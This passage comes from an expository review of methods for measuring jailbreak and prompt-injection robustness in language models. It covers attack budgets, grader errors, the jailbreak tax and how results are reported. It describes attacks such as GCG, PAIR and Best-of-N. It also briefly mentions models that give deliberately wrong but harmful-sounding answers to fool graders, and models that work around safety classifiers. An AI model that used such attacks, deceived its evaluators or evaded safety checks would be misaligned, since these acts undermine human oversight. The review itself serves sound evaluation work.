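Under all three attacks, Tulu 3 was hardest to break after supervised fine-tuning and became easier in the later training stages. The final version, which is the one developers normally release, took about half as much computation to break with templates as the supervised fine-tuned version. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest this happened because the preference data contained few attacks and the final stage rewarded correct answers at the expense of careful refusals, but they tested neither explanation.

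The four versions rank in the same order by success rate after ten steps, so counting steps would also have shown the decline. Measuring computation is more useful for comparing different attacks. All three attacks succeeded on every request to the base model, but GCG used 6.4 times as much computation as JailBroken to succeed on half of them. A result of "not reached" is weak evidence of safety, because ten steps is a very short run for a gradient search.

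Ehghaghi and colleagues also compared Qwen3 4B with a version that had received extra safety training by reinforcement learning. Under PAIR, the ordinary model was more robust at low budgets and the safety-trained model was more robust at higher budgets. Under GCG, the extra training made the model less robust at every budget, and the attack's success rate within ten steps rose from 36% to 67%. The safety training had used attacks written in natural language, whereas GCG finds strings that look nothing like them.

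### Calls, computation or money

He and colleagues prefer to measure budgets in calls because every black-box attack has to make them, anyone can count them, and companies limit them. A service can slow down or suspend an account that keeps sending suspicious requests. Computation is harder to count because nobody outside the company knows how much a closed model uses for an answer.

Ehghaghi and colleagues reply that steps of different attacks are not comparable units of effort. Measurements in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) support this. Against Llama 3.1 8B, one step of GCG took about 87 times as much computation as generating one 256-token answer. One step of AutoDAN, which generates new prompts from a population of old ones, took about 420 times as much as generating that answer.

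One drawback of measuring safety by compute is that larger models take more compute to attack even if they are no harder to fool. In Ehghaghi and colleagues' tests, the compute GCG needed to reach 50% risk grew 20-fold, from 20.0 TFLOPs for the smallest Qwen 2.5 model to 399.7 for the largest. Most of the increase comes from model size, since the larger model has about 15 times as many parameters and each step therefore takes about 15 times as much compute. An attacker who owns the hardware has to pay for that compute, but someone who sends prompts to a commercial service pays for it only through the service's price, because the computation happens on the company's machines.

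The unit used to measure the budget can change the best way to attack. Biroli considers an attacker who tries N variations of a request and takes M answers to each. Let R(M) be minus the logarithm of the probability that all M answers to a random variation are harmless. The whole attack then fails with probability exp(−N · R(M)). If every answer uses the same amount of the budget, the attacker should take only one answer per variation (M = 1), because variations differ in how well they work and a second answer to a poor variation will probably fail too.

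When the attacker counts computation, though, extra answers come at a discount, because the model has to read each variation only once. If reading costs as much as r answers, the attack costs C = N(r + M), and the chance that it fails is

exp(−C · R(M) / (r + M))

The attacker should then choose the M that maximises R(M) / (r + M). For one of Biroli's fitted models, this M is about four answers per variation when r = 1 and nine when r = 4.

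A budget in dollars can combine calls, rented processors and wages in one figure. Ehghaghi and colleagues point out that the dollar cost of computation depends on the hardware or the contract. Prices also change, so a dollar figure soon goes out of date unless the tester also gives the quantities behind it. A dollar budget also leaves out some limits on the attacker. Best-of-N attempts cost only cents each, but an attacker whose account has been closed cannot buy more at that price.

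The best unit for an attacker's budget is therefore whatever the attacker is likely to run out of first. For a model behind a commercial service, that is usually queries. For a model with public weights, where nobody can count or block queries, it is computation. For attacks that people write by hand, it is their time.

### Human hours and the attacker's skill

An early study that measured people's time was *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues trained a classifier to screen a story-writing model's output and reject any sentence in which a character came to harm. They then trained it further on failures people had found, automatic paraphrases of those failures, and failures people had found with a software tool. The tool highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier and suggested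 replacements.

On ordinary story continuations, failures were very rare even before adversarial training. In a test set of 100,033 continuations, 2,447 contained an injury. The original classifier missed two of these, and the three adversarially trained versions missed three, two and two. All four were so strict that they also rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences. This average-case test was far too small to rank them, and Ziegler and colleagues note that random sampling is a very inefficient way to compare classifiers this reliable.

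The time that paid contractors needed to find a failure did separate the first version from the last:

| Classifier | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 minutes | 13 minutes |
| After all adversarial training | 44 minutes | 26 minutes |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time needed to find a failure, with no measurable change on ordinary text. Without the tool, the increase was 2.2-fold (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 3.5). The gain was modest in absolute terms, since a contractor with the tool could still find a failure every 26 minutes, or about nine in four hours. The failures people found in the final classifier seemed less blatant, but this was the judgement of one researcher who rated ten examples per classifier.

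Some attackers also achieve more in an hour of work than others. Using the same tool, members of the research team produced more blatant failures than the contractors, who tended to submit borderline cases.

*Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* measures this effect with language models as the attackers. The study pairs attackers and targets drawn from 27 models and uses two attacks, PAIR and Crescendo, the second of which escalates over a conversation. It first removes the safety training from open models so that they don't refuse to act as attackers. The capability gap is the difference between the attacker's and target's scores on a benchmark such as MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Attack success depends strongly on this gap and drops sharply once the target is more capable than the attacker.

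A hundred calls by a weak attacker are a smaller budget than a hundred calls by a strong one. To keep their comparison fair, He and colleagues used the same small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, for every attack that needs a language model. Their results therefore probably understate what TAP or PAIR could do to GPT-5 with a stronger attacking model. Best-of-N uses no attacking model and would not improve, so its lead over TAP on Llama 3.1 8B might disappear if TAP had a stronger one.

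The capability study suggests that human attackers may become ineffective against future models because their abilities stay roughly fixed. Human hours would then be a poor unit for measuring attacker budgets, since most people would fail however long they tried. But people still outperformed the automated search in Nasr and colleagues' 2025 tests of prompt injection, and a method that one gifted attacker discovers soon becomes available to others.

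### Fitted curves, and curves that cross

A curve of success against budget avoids the choice of a single budget. Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, fitted one to each of four kinds of attack, with computation as the budget. They used a saturating exponential, which in its simplest form is

S(C) = S_max · (1 − e^(−C/c))

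S_max is the level at which success stops growing, and c sets how much computation the attack needs to approach it. Attacks that reworded the prompt generally needed less computation than attacks that optimised it token by token, and misinformation was easier to obtain than other kinds of harm.

Two such curves can easily cross. Suppose one attack has a ceiling of 60% and a small c, and another has a ceiling of 90% and a c ten times as large. The first leads at low budgets and the second at high ones, so a test at a single budget shows only which attack leads at that budget.

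An earlier study, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), relates the odds of success to computation κ by a power law:

ρ / (1 − ρ) = 10ᵇ · κᵃ

Here ρ is the attack success rate, and a and b are fitted constants. If a is 0.5, ten times the computation multiplies the odds by about three. This curve climbs towards 100%, like the Beta law for repeated attempts, whereas Wang and colleagues' curve levels off at S_max. The two kinds of curve can look alike over the budgets a tester can test, yet differ for an attacker with a hundred times as much computation. A developer who read S_max as the model's worst case could be far too optimistic.

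Models' curves can cross as well. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) tested 30 image classifiers trained to resist attack. They varied how far the attacker could change each picture, which limits the search space rather than the attacker's budget. Leaderboards usually fix this perturbation size at one standard value, but Scionis and colleagues plotted the share of pictures each classifier still labelled correctly as it grew.

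They show two pairs of classifiers whose ranking reverses when the permitted change is larger than the standard size. For the CIFAR-10 pair, they measured the change by its overall (Euclidean) length. At the standard size, one classifier kept 71.1% accuracy under a widely used set of attacks and the other kept 58.9%. With larger changes, the second did better, and their scores over the whole range were almost equal. Complete reversals may be uncommon between classifiers that are far apart, but smaller shifts were common. Of the 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers, 17 moved by at least five places in the ranking as the permitted change varied.

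Unequal budgets can still support the conclusion that the less-tested model is worse, because extending a search can only uncover more failures. If a new classifier already does worse after 4,000 queries than an established one does after 12,000, a longer search can't improve the new one's result, and the tester can reject it early. Scionis and colleagues give an example in which this saves two-thirds of the budget. The comparison still depends on the attacks used, because a better attack might reveal that the established classifier was no stronger.

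### The cost of a successful attack

One objection to worst-case search as a whole is that if no request is perfectly safe, unlimited attempts will eventually obtain every target. An attack success rate near 100% would then not distinguish a careless developer from a careful one.

Ehghaghi and colleagues answer with an idea from classical computer security, the work factor, which is the effort an attacker must spend to break a system. Encryption also fails against an unlimited search, since anyone who could try all of the roughly 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values of a 128-bit key would find the right one. People rely on encryption because nobody can try that many. On this view, a developer needs a model that takes more effort to break than the result is worth to the attacker, even if the model can still fail.

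Some developers of defences have begun to report how much effort attacks take as well as how often they succeed. In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to reason about where a conversation is heading before it replies. The average success rate of seven multi-turn attacks fell from 74.9% to 14.5%, and they report that each remaining success took the attacker significantly more effort.

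The work factor, the least compute that any successful attack needs, is a better measure than success without a budget. It is hard to establish for a language model because a tester knows only the attacks already tried. The compute measured for a successful attack is therefore an upper bound on the work factor, just as a measured failure rate is a lower bound on the worst case. The ordinary Qwen3 4B had an infinite compute to 50% risk under GCG, but JailBroken reached 50% risk with 21.2 TFLOPs, so the model's work factor for that level of risk is at most 21.2 TFLOPs. The extra safety training raised JailBroken's figure only to 24.5 TFLOPs, a much smaller change than under the other two attacks.

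Whether an attack is worth its cost also depends on how much the attacker values a success. Ehghaghi and colleagues count all harmful answers equally and leave weighting them by value to future work. A cost of a few hundred dollars may deter someone who wants an insulting article, but it won't deter a group that wants help with a weapon, since a single good answer could justify months of effort.

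Reuse is a more serious problem. Finding the key to one person's encrypted files does not open anyone else's, but a prompt that breaks a model usually works for every user of that model. If the search costs S and each later use costs u, the average cost over k uses is

S / k + u

The cost of a $10,000 search is a weaker deterrent when other people can reuse the result. If a thousand people each use it once, at ten cents a use, the average cost is $10.10 per person, and everyone except the person who ran the search pays ten cents.

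*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024), which also measures attacks by total computation, acknowledges that a table of ready-made jailbreaks would count as requiring no computation. It argues that such attacks don't last because developers tend to patch public prompts. Results from He and colleagues partly support this. The CodeAttack templates, which date from 2024, succeeded on at most 33% of requests to the three commercial models, but on 86% and 76% of requests to two open models that OpenAI released in 2025. Developers cannot patch copies of an open model that other people have already downloaded, the way they can update a model on their own servers.

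An attacker can also run the part of the search that takes the most compute on a different model. Ehghaghi and colleagues optimised suffixes on Qwen 2.5 0.5B, a very small open model, and sent them to Qwen3 8B, which stood in for a closed commercial one. The suffixes worked on 15% of requests, and further optimisation on the small model brought little improvement. This rate is low, but the search made no calls to the target, so a limit on calls would not have slowed it.

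## When the search finds errors in the grader

An attack success rate depends on the grader, which is the person, classifier or language model that decides whether an output counts as a failure. A search keeps the outputs that the grader scores as worst, and these may be harmful answers or harmless ones that the grader scored wrongly. The measured failure rate is therefore a lower bound on the worst case only if the grader is right about the outputs the search selects.

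### A 1% error rate over a hundred attempts

Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, and its grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. A test with one attempt per request reports a failure rate of about 1%. If an attacker makes 100 attempts at each request, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. The tester would report that the attack had obtained nearly two-thirds of its targets from a perfectly safe model. (This assumes that the grader's errors are spread evenly. If they cluster on a few requests, the figure is lower.)

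Now suppose that each attempt at a request has a chance p of getting a harmful answer, and that the grader recognises every harmful answer but also flags a share f of the harmless ones. The share of flagged answers that are really harmful is

p / (p + f(1 − p))

With f at 1%, this is 92% for a request with p = 10%, but only 9% for a request with p = 0.1%. Requests that succeed only after many attempts mostly have a low p, so the late successes in a long search are the least trustworthy. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives a similar result for mathematics problems. The more attempts a model needed before an automatic checker accepted an answer, the more likely that answer was wrong. Human experts who re-marked a sample found the same trend.

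Grader errors do much less harm in short searches. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) considers a system that generates N answers and submits one that a checker accepted. False alarms lower its chance of submitting a correct answer by at most N times the false-alarm rate. If that rate is 1%, the loss is at most five percentage points for five answers, but for 100 answers the limit is 100 points, which rules nothing out.

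Failures that the grader misses also matter less in a long search, because additional attempts can make up for them. A grader that overlooks half of the harmful answers roughly doubles the number of attempts needed to reach the same measured success rate. However, additional attempts also produce more false alarms.

Sampling the winning prompt again guards against a lucky output, but it does not help if the grader misreads the same kind of answer every time. This can be worse when the grader's score guides the search, because the search may then select for answers that fool the grader. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of graders that mark reasoning problems, reports that single symbols or stock opening phrases raised the average false-positive rate to 80.6% for Llama 3 70B and 14.6% for GPT-4o.

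### What people found in the flagged answers

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested how often language model answers graded as harmful really are. It ran five attacks on four open models, using 100 requests from HarmBench, and kept the answers that StrongREJECT, a widely used grader, scored as harmful. People then rated 6,642 of these answers from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counting as harmful. Only 1,437, or about 22%, were harmful. (The paper gives 22% as the share of harmless answers, but its counts and its description of the ratings show that these were the majority.) The raters were also lenient, counting an answer as harmful if it tried to comply, even if its instructions wouldn't work.

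The team then tested four other graders on 2,746 of the answers, half of which the raters had judged harmful. On average, the graders did only slightly better than guessing. Their accuracy depended on the combination of model and attack. HarmBench's grader was right 45% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B's answers to plain requests and 58% on Gemma 27B's.

Changing a grader's cut-off score would not have fixed this. A grader called JailJudge scored a random harmful answer from Llama 3.1 8B higher than a random harmless one 64% of the time for GCG, and 48% of the time for a version of GCG that uses a grader's verdicts to guide the search. Guessing would give 50%.

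This test was hard because it included only answers that StrongREJECT had already flagged, which left out most of the plain refusals that any grader recognises. The graders would be much more accurate over all of a model's answers. But a search returns flagged answers, so the low figures are the relevant ones for an attack success rate.

In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks, but the lowest after the team multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its reported successes that people had confirmed. Hughes and colleagues checked every flagged answer by hand, so their Best-of-N results on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o are more reliable.

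Multiplying in this way overcorrects when an attack has several hits on the same request, since only one of them has to be real. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, two people reviewed 400 answers that StrongREJECT had flagged. They confirmed 59% of the hits from attacks that sampled a single answer, and 54% of those from runs in which only one of many answers was flagged. Most successful runs had several hits, so correcting for false alarms lowered GCG's success rate with 50 samples on Llama 3.1 8B only slightly, from 65% to 62%.

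That small correction is reasonable if the grader's errors on one request are largely independent. But *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that accuracy varied widely between requests, which suggests that a grader that misreads one answer to a request will often misread the next. The two studies also confirmed very different shares of the same grader's hits, so a tester can't apply one study's correction factor to another.

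### Less refusal, but no more harm

In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, human ratings of how harmful the flagged answers were stayed roughly flat as the attacks were optimised further, and the answers did not become easier to grade. People rated only flagged answers, so these ratings don't measure how many answers were flagged.

*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* used an automatic grader to examine all the answers. On Llama 3.1 8B, GCG reduced refusals as it ran, but the harmful share of the remaining answers hardly changed. Rewarding the search directly for harmful content produced much the same pattern. One exception was the Llama 2 model that Qi and colleagues had trained to refuse even after a harmful opening.

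These results fit the evidence that refusal depends heavily on the first few tokens of an answer. The search gets the model past the refusal, but the quality of the rest of the answer depends on the model's knowledge and how well it can use that knowledge under attack.

### The jailbreak tax

A model that complies may still give a wrong answer. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this without having to judge whether instructions for a weapon would work. They made Llama 3.1 models refuse mathematics or biology questions with known answers, attacked the models, and marked the answers they obtained. The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that the attack costs:

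(original accuracy − accuracy under attack) / original accuracy

The second accuracy covers only the questions that the model answered, so refusals do not count towards the tax.

The PAIR attack reduced accuracy on mathematics by up to 92%. Some of this loss may have come from PAIR's rewriting of the prompt, which could alter the question. Filling the prompt with example answers reduced accuracy only a little, as did fine-tuning the refusals away. Nikolić and colleagues also reworded mathematics problems in terms of bombs and other dangerous subjects, so that Claude 3.5 Haiku's ordinary safety training made it refuse them. PAIR and TAP got answers more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26%. Across attacks, the success rate did not clearly indicate how much accuracy fell.

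Jailbreaks reduce accuracy much less in stronger models. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 28 attacks on Anthropic's Claude models with five sets of science questions. The average loss of accuracy was 33.1% for Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting. The strongest attack reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only about 2%, and it got past Anthropic's safety classifiers at least 92% of the time on the models that had them. Within that attack, prompts that evaded the classifier more successfully did not reduce accuracy more.

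Nikolić and colleagues had found no such benefit from using a larger Llama model. The choice of attacks may explain the difference. In the Anthropic study, 19 of the 28 attacks disguised the text with a cipher, and weaker models often failed to decode it. Losses were also larger on questions that required more reasoning, and in a preliminary test on a longer task, the loss averaged 40% for a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training. The loss may therefore be large on some tasks, but a developer still can't dismiss successful attacks on a strong model by assuming that the answers are poor.

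Some wrong answers may have another cause. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* found that some frontier models respond to harmful requests with text that sounds harmful but is subtly incorrect, and that more capable models do this better. A grader without expert knowledge would count such an answer as a successful attack.

### Two detectors on the same pictures

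Graders of generated images have the same problem. Zhu measured nudity rates for explicit prompts with NudeNet, which detects exposed body parts. Zhu also ran the same pictures through a detector that classifies each picture as a whole.

| Model | NudeNet | Whole-picture classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.2% | 44.3% |
| SLD | 85.5% | 43.1% |
| UCE | 16.4% | 20.2% |
| ESD | 9.8% | 3.5% |

Both detectors rank the models in the same order, but they give different estimates of how well the erasure worked. UCE cut nudity by 81% according to NudeNet and by 54% according to the other detector.

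A third detector, based on CLIP, differed even more, flagging 29% to 99% of pictures where NudeNet flagged 0.8% to 18%. These figures must come from a different set of prompts than the table's, since NudeNet flagged 88.2% of the original model's pictures there. The two detectors agreed only slightly about individual pictures, but they ranked the original model and three erasure methods identically. A developer could use either detector to choose between these methods, but neither detector's percentages are a dependable estimate of how often a user would see nudity.

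If a detector's error rates are known, a tester can correct for them:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Zhu assumed that the detector flags 90% to 98% of nude pictures (its sensitivity) and passes 95% to 99% of other pictures (its specificity). Adjusting for these errors changes UCE's 16.4% to a range of 12.3% to 17.3%, and RECE's 1.4% to a range of 0% to 0.45%. All of RECE's roughly 21 flagged pictures could therefore be false alarms, which weakens these pictures as evidence that Zhu's barrier for RECE was too high.

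These pictures came from ordinary sampling. A search that tried many prompts and kept any picture NudeNet flagged would collect NudeNet's false alarms, just as Best-of-N collects those of a text grader.

### A model that refuses everything

A test can also make a model look safer than it is. If every prompt in the test is harmful, a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score, even if it cannot distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

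Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, studied this with encoded prompts, which disguise a request to get it past safety training. Their main encoding replaces letters with similar-looking characters from other alphabets. They sent four open models 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on the same themes, in plain text and encoded, and calculated the harm gap:

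harm gap = refusal rate on harmful requests − refusal rate on harmless requests

| Model | Plain: harmful refused | Plain: harmless refused | Plain: harm gap | Encoded: harmful refused | Encoded: harmless refused | Encoded: harm gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 10% | 82 points | 99% | 99% | 0 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 92% | 11% | 81 points | 91% | 30% | 61 points |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95% | 16% | 79 points | 93% | 48% | 45 points |
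| Mistral 7B | 38% | 1% | 37 points | 91% | 63% | 28 points |

Llama refused 99% of encoded harmful prompts, slightly more than the other models, so it would look safest in a test of those prompts alone. But it refused harmless encoded requests just as often, while Qwen still refused harmful requests more often than harmless ones. Mistral looks far safer under attack than without one because the encoding made it refuse many more requests of both kinds.

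The encoded requests came inside a template that told the model to expect encoded text, and for Llama the template alone removed most of the gap. When Zhang and colleagues put ordinary text in the same template, Llama refused 83% of the harmless requests. Qwen refused only 12%, and its gap shrank because of the encoded characters.

Testing only harmful prompts can also hide an improvement. Between the first and last stages of Tülu 3's safety and skills training, refusal of encoded harmful requests fell from 99% to 94%, which could be due to chance. But the harm gap rose from 20 to 46 points, mostly because the model refused fewer harmless requests.

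The effect's size depends on the encoding. Llama's gap was zero with the first encoding but 18 points with the second. All four models are small, and Zhang and colleagues make no claim about frontier models. They also take no position on whether a model should refuse text in odd characters, which few ordinary users send. A developer might reasonably block such text, but the resulting refusal rate would not show that the model could recognise a harmful request.

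### Checking the hits and the refusals

A second grader that isn't used in the search can remove many false successes. In the example with 100 attempts, the first grader produced a false success on 63% of requests. Suppose the tester passes each of these to a second grader that also wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers. If its errors are independent of the first grader's, false successes remain on about 0.6% of requests. If it repeats half of the first grader's mistakes, they remain on 32%. The tester has to keep the second grader out of the search, because otherwise the search will select answers that both graders wrongly flag.

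Real graders share mistakes. On some requests in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the graders agreed almost unanimously but were usually wrong. *Checking the Checkers* reports that a panel of nine frontier models used as graders gave only about as much information as two independent votes. A second grader is therefore a useful filter, but adding more graders does not replace human review.

People only need to review the hits, so the work is manageable even after a million attempts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several hits per request instead of stopping at the first, which gives reviewers more chances to find a real one. Reviewers can tell whether the model complied, but for technical subjects they may need expert knowledge, or a parallel test with known answers, to tell whether the answer is useful. Reviewing hits can't reveal failures the grader missed, so someone also has to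 read a sample of the unflagged answers.

Harmless requests sent in the same format as the attack show whether the model is refusing because of the harm or just the format, and they can also expose a bad grader. When Zhang and colleagues ran an automatic jailbreak grader on answers to plain harmless requests, it flagged 61% to 70% of them as successful attacks. The grader was in effect counting any answer that wasn't a refusal as a success, so they reported no attack success rates. A tester can extend this check to a long search by running the attack on harmless targets with the same budget and counting how many "successes" the grader reports.

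## How to report the gap, and what developers publish

After checking the hits, a tester has two rates to report, one for plain requests or ordinary use and one for the search. Readers tend to remember a single number, and the choice of number can change which model seems to have the larger gap.

### Differences, ratios and zeros

An optimised prefix raised the success rate for Van Gogh's style from 2% to 32% on the image generator that had the style erased with ESD, and from 62% to 94% on the one that had it erased with UCE. Four ways of summarising these two pairs of rates give three different impressions.

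| Measure | ESD, 2% to 32% | UCE, 62% to 94% |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | 30 points | 32 points |
| Ratio of success rates | 16 | 1.5 |
| Share of previously safe requests lost | 31% | 84% |
| Ratio of odds | 23 | 10 |

The difference is the number of extra requests, out of every hundred, on which the attacker succeeds. It makes the two gaps look alike, partly because UCE's rate could rise by only 38 points. The ratio measures how badly the plain-request test would have misled a developer who relied on it, and the result is far worse for ESD. The third measure is the share of the apparent protection that the search removed, which is worse for UCE. Each measure is valid, but a reader given only one can't work out the others. The two original rates take no more space to report, and a reader can calculate every measure from them.

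Ratios are also unstable when the lower rate is small. Suppose each rate comes from 50 requests, so 2% means one success. A second success on plain requests would halve the ratio to 8 but reduce the difference by only two points. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from 16 to 44 points for the difference, and from 2 to more than 100 for the ratio.

If the average-case test finds no failures, the ratio has no finite value. This happened with Claude Opus 4.6 in the contests run by Jain and colleagues, with 315 contests per defending model. Attacks on Claude succeeded in none of the first rounds but in 7.9% of contests within 15 rounds. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rates were 1.0% and 16.8%, a ratio of about 17. Claude was more robust on both tests, yet its ratio is infinite.

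The rule of three partly fixes this. Zero successes in 315 independent contests are compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.95%, so the ratio is at least 8. But when the count is zero, the ratio mostly reflects the size of the average-case test. Ten times as many first rounds without a success would have raised the bound to about 83, with no change in the model. The usual fix, adding half a failure to the count, has the same defect.

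### The budget needed to reach a threshold

Differences and ratios describe the gap at one attacker budget. A curve of attack success against budget shows how the gap grows and whether the ranking of two attacks or two models changes as the budget increases, but it can't be put in a headline or a procurement rule.

Feng and colleagues propose a single number taken from the curve, Budget@τ, which is the predicted number of attempts per request needed to reach an attack success rate of τ. It resembles the compute to 50% risk, with attempts in place of computation. Rearranging their forecasting law gives

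Budget@τ ≈ n · [(1 − ASR@n) / (1 − τ)]^(1/a)

where n is the number of attempts already made and a is the fitted exponent that sets how fast the surviving requests give way. They tried it on three combinations of attack, model and grader, using 200 attempts to predict the budget for 95% success. The predictions were 466, 382 and 197 attempts, and the true figures were 484, 320 and 223.

Those thresholds were close to the budget already used. At much larger budgets, the exponent 1/a magnifies every error. If an attack has succeeded on 75% of requests after 100 attempts, the formula gives 95% success at 2,500 attempts for a = 0.5, about 5,600 for a = 0.4 and about 21,000 for a = 0.3. A report that predicts a budget should therefore also give the range implied by the uncertainty in a.

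The choice of threshold can also change how attacks rank. Feng and colleagues' fits for GPT-4.1-mini imply that ADV-LLM, the model trained to write adversarial text, passes 25% success on its first attempt, while random text changes need three. To reach 95%, random changes would need about 2,900 attempts and ADV-LLM roughly 20 million. The second figure is too large to check in practice, and if a few requests never succeed, no number of attempts is enough. It is safer to choose a threshold that the search has reached, and otherwise to report "more than 1,000 attempts".

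A threshold of 50% or 95% also suits some harms better than others. For instructions that could help someone build a weapon, the developer may care most about the smallest budget at which an attack succeeds on any target.

### Whose curve is it?

In their 2026 survey, *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban warn against labeling such a budget curve with the model's name and treating it as a property of the model. They call the curve "descriptive of that generator and judge", meaning the attack and the grader. They add that near-duplicate attempts, independent variations and adaptive attempts all produce different curves on the same model.

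Feng and colleagues' data show how much the choice of grader can affect the result. Their two graders differed by only four points after 1,000 attempts with random text changes against GPT-4.1-mini. But the budget formula gives about 2,900 attempts to reach 95% success under one grader and about 14,000 under the other.

The choice of attack matters just as much. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) ran four families of automated attack on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, using 7,826 harmful requests. Its adaptive attacks mostly either succeeded within one or two rewrites of the prompt or failed, so a curve for them would flatten early. But the swarm attack on Gemini 4 Argon was still gaining well beyond 150 queries. Neither curve shows how the models tested would fare against the other kind of attack.

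### What a reader needs beside the figure

Six pieces of information make a reported gap interpretable, and each prevents a particular mistake.

- The tester should use the same targets and the same grader on both sides. Otherwise the gap includes any difference in how hard the requests are and how strict the grader is.
- The threat model has to be explicit. Receler, for example, looked much weaker against an attacker who could supply an embedding than against typed prompts.
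- The tester should fix the budget and the stopping rule in advance, since anyone who picks the budget after seeing the curve can make the gap look large or small. Ulurmak and Kurban recommend a sequence of budgets, with results both per attempt and cumulative.
- Both rates need confidence intervals. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.
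- The unmodified model belongs in the report as a baseline. Without it, a defence can get credit for resistance the model already had, as GPT-5 Mini did against AgentDojo's fixed attack.
- The report should say whether the attack was adaptive. In the study of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, fixed disguises such as ciphers and role play succeeded at most 0.2% of the time, despite about 50,000 attempts against each model. Almost all the confirmed jailbreaks came from attacks that rewrote the prompt after a refusal.

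The list in Ulurmak and Kurban's survey overlaps with this one and adds the exact system under test, including the model version, system prompt, randomness settings and permitted tools. These details can affect the results. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5, with the same weights, handled harmful requests better in the company's chat application, whose system prompt contains safety instructions, than through the programming interface without a system prompt. For defences, the list also includes loss of usefulness, needless refusals, added delay and extra computation.

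Testers can sometimes get tighter intervals by dividing the same number of attempts differently among requests. With about 800 attempts in total, Feng and colleagues' forecasts were off by 2.98 percentage points with ten attempts at each of 80 requests, compared with 3.46 points with 40 requests and 3.42 with 159. In a simulation with 10,000 attempts, the estimate of the exponent a was most certain with about ten attempts at each of 1,000 requests. A tester on a small budget should usually find more requests before making hundreds of attempts at each one.

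### Anthropic's system cards

When developers release a model, they describe its abilities and safety tests in a system card. Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 came close to reporting a curve. According to VentureBeat, it broke down the success of prompt injection by the setting the agent worked in, the number of attempts and whether extra safeguards were on.

| Setting | Attempts | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
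|---|---|---|---|
| Graphical interface, extended thinking | 1 | 17.8% | – |
| Graphical interface, extended thinking | 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Constrained coding | 200 | 0% | – |

In the graphical interface, repeated attempts raised the attack success rate by 61 percentage points, to 4.4 times the single-attempt rate. The safeguards lowered the rate at 200 attempts by 21.5 points, but attacks still succeeded more often than not. Readers would have badly underestimated the risk from the single-attempt rate alone, and would have concluded there was none from the coding result alone.

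The rates alone do not show how reassuring the zero is. If it comes from 200 independent attempts in total, the true success rate per attempt could still be as high as 1.5%. If testers made 200 attempts in each of many scenarios, that upper bound is much lower. Reports should give the number of targets beside each percentage for the same reason they should give intervals.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, covers both kinds of test. It has separate parts on single harmful requests, harmless requests, longer conversations, attempts to defeat the safeguards, and prompt injection in coding, computer use and web browsing. Many readers will read only the executive summary, which reports these results in words. Anthropic calls Mythos 5.1 its "most robust model to date" on an external prompt-injection benchmark and says it has found no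 evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1. The summary's only percentage is an average-case figure. Fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions inside the company involved the model working around safety classifiers or permission checks, or starting helper agents with those checks disabled.

The summary doesn't include the amount of testing behind either worst-case statement. Finding no critical jailbreak after a weekend of testing would mean much less than finding none after a year. Anthropic had also described Mythos 5 as achieving the best result yet on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, but record results have the same weakness. A customer can learn from a series of records that attacks are getting harder, but not how many attempts the latest model withstands.

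A gap is also hard to work out when the two results come from versions of a model with different safeguards. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable has stronger safeguards in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic ran its standard harmful-request tests on Mythos, whereas the statement about critical jailbreaks concerns Fable. The card clearly identifies the version used in each test, and each choice suits its purpose, but subtracting one result from the other would mix the effect of the search with the effect of the safeguards.

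Fixing a standard in advance also matters outside jailbreak testing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reviews the card that followed in November and complains that readers don't know what score on the biology tests would have triggered the company's next risk threshold. The same complaint would apply to a budget threshold chosen after the results.

### Repeated attempts at NIST and expert hours in Britain

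Government testers have published both kinds of budget figure. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, then part of the standards agency NIST, used the AgentDojo benchmark to test whether planted instructions could hijack an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, while the best new attack, developed with testers from the UK's institute, succeeded 81%. In a separate comparison, the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25.

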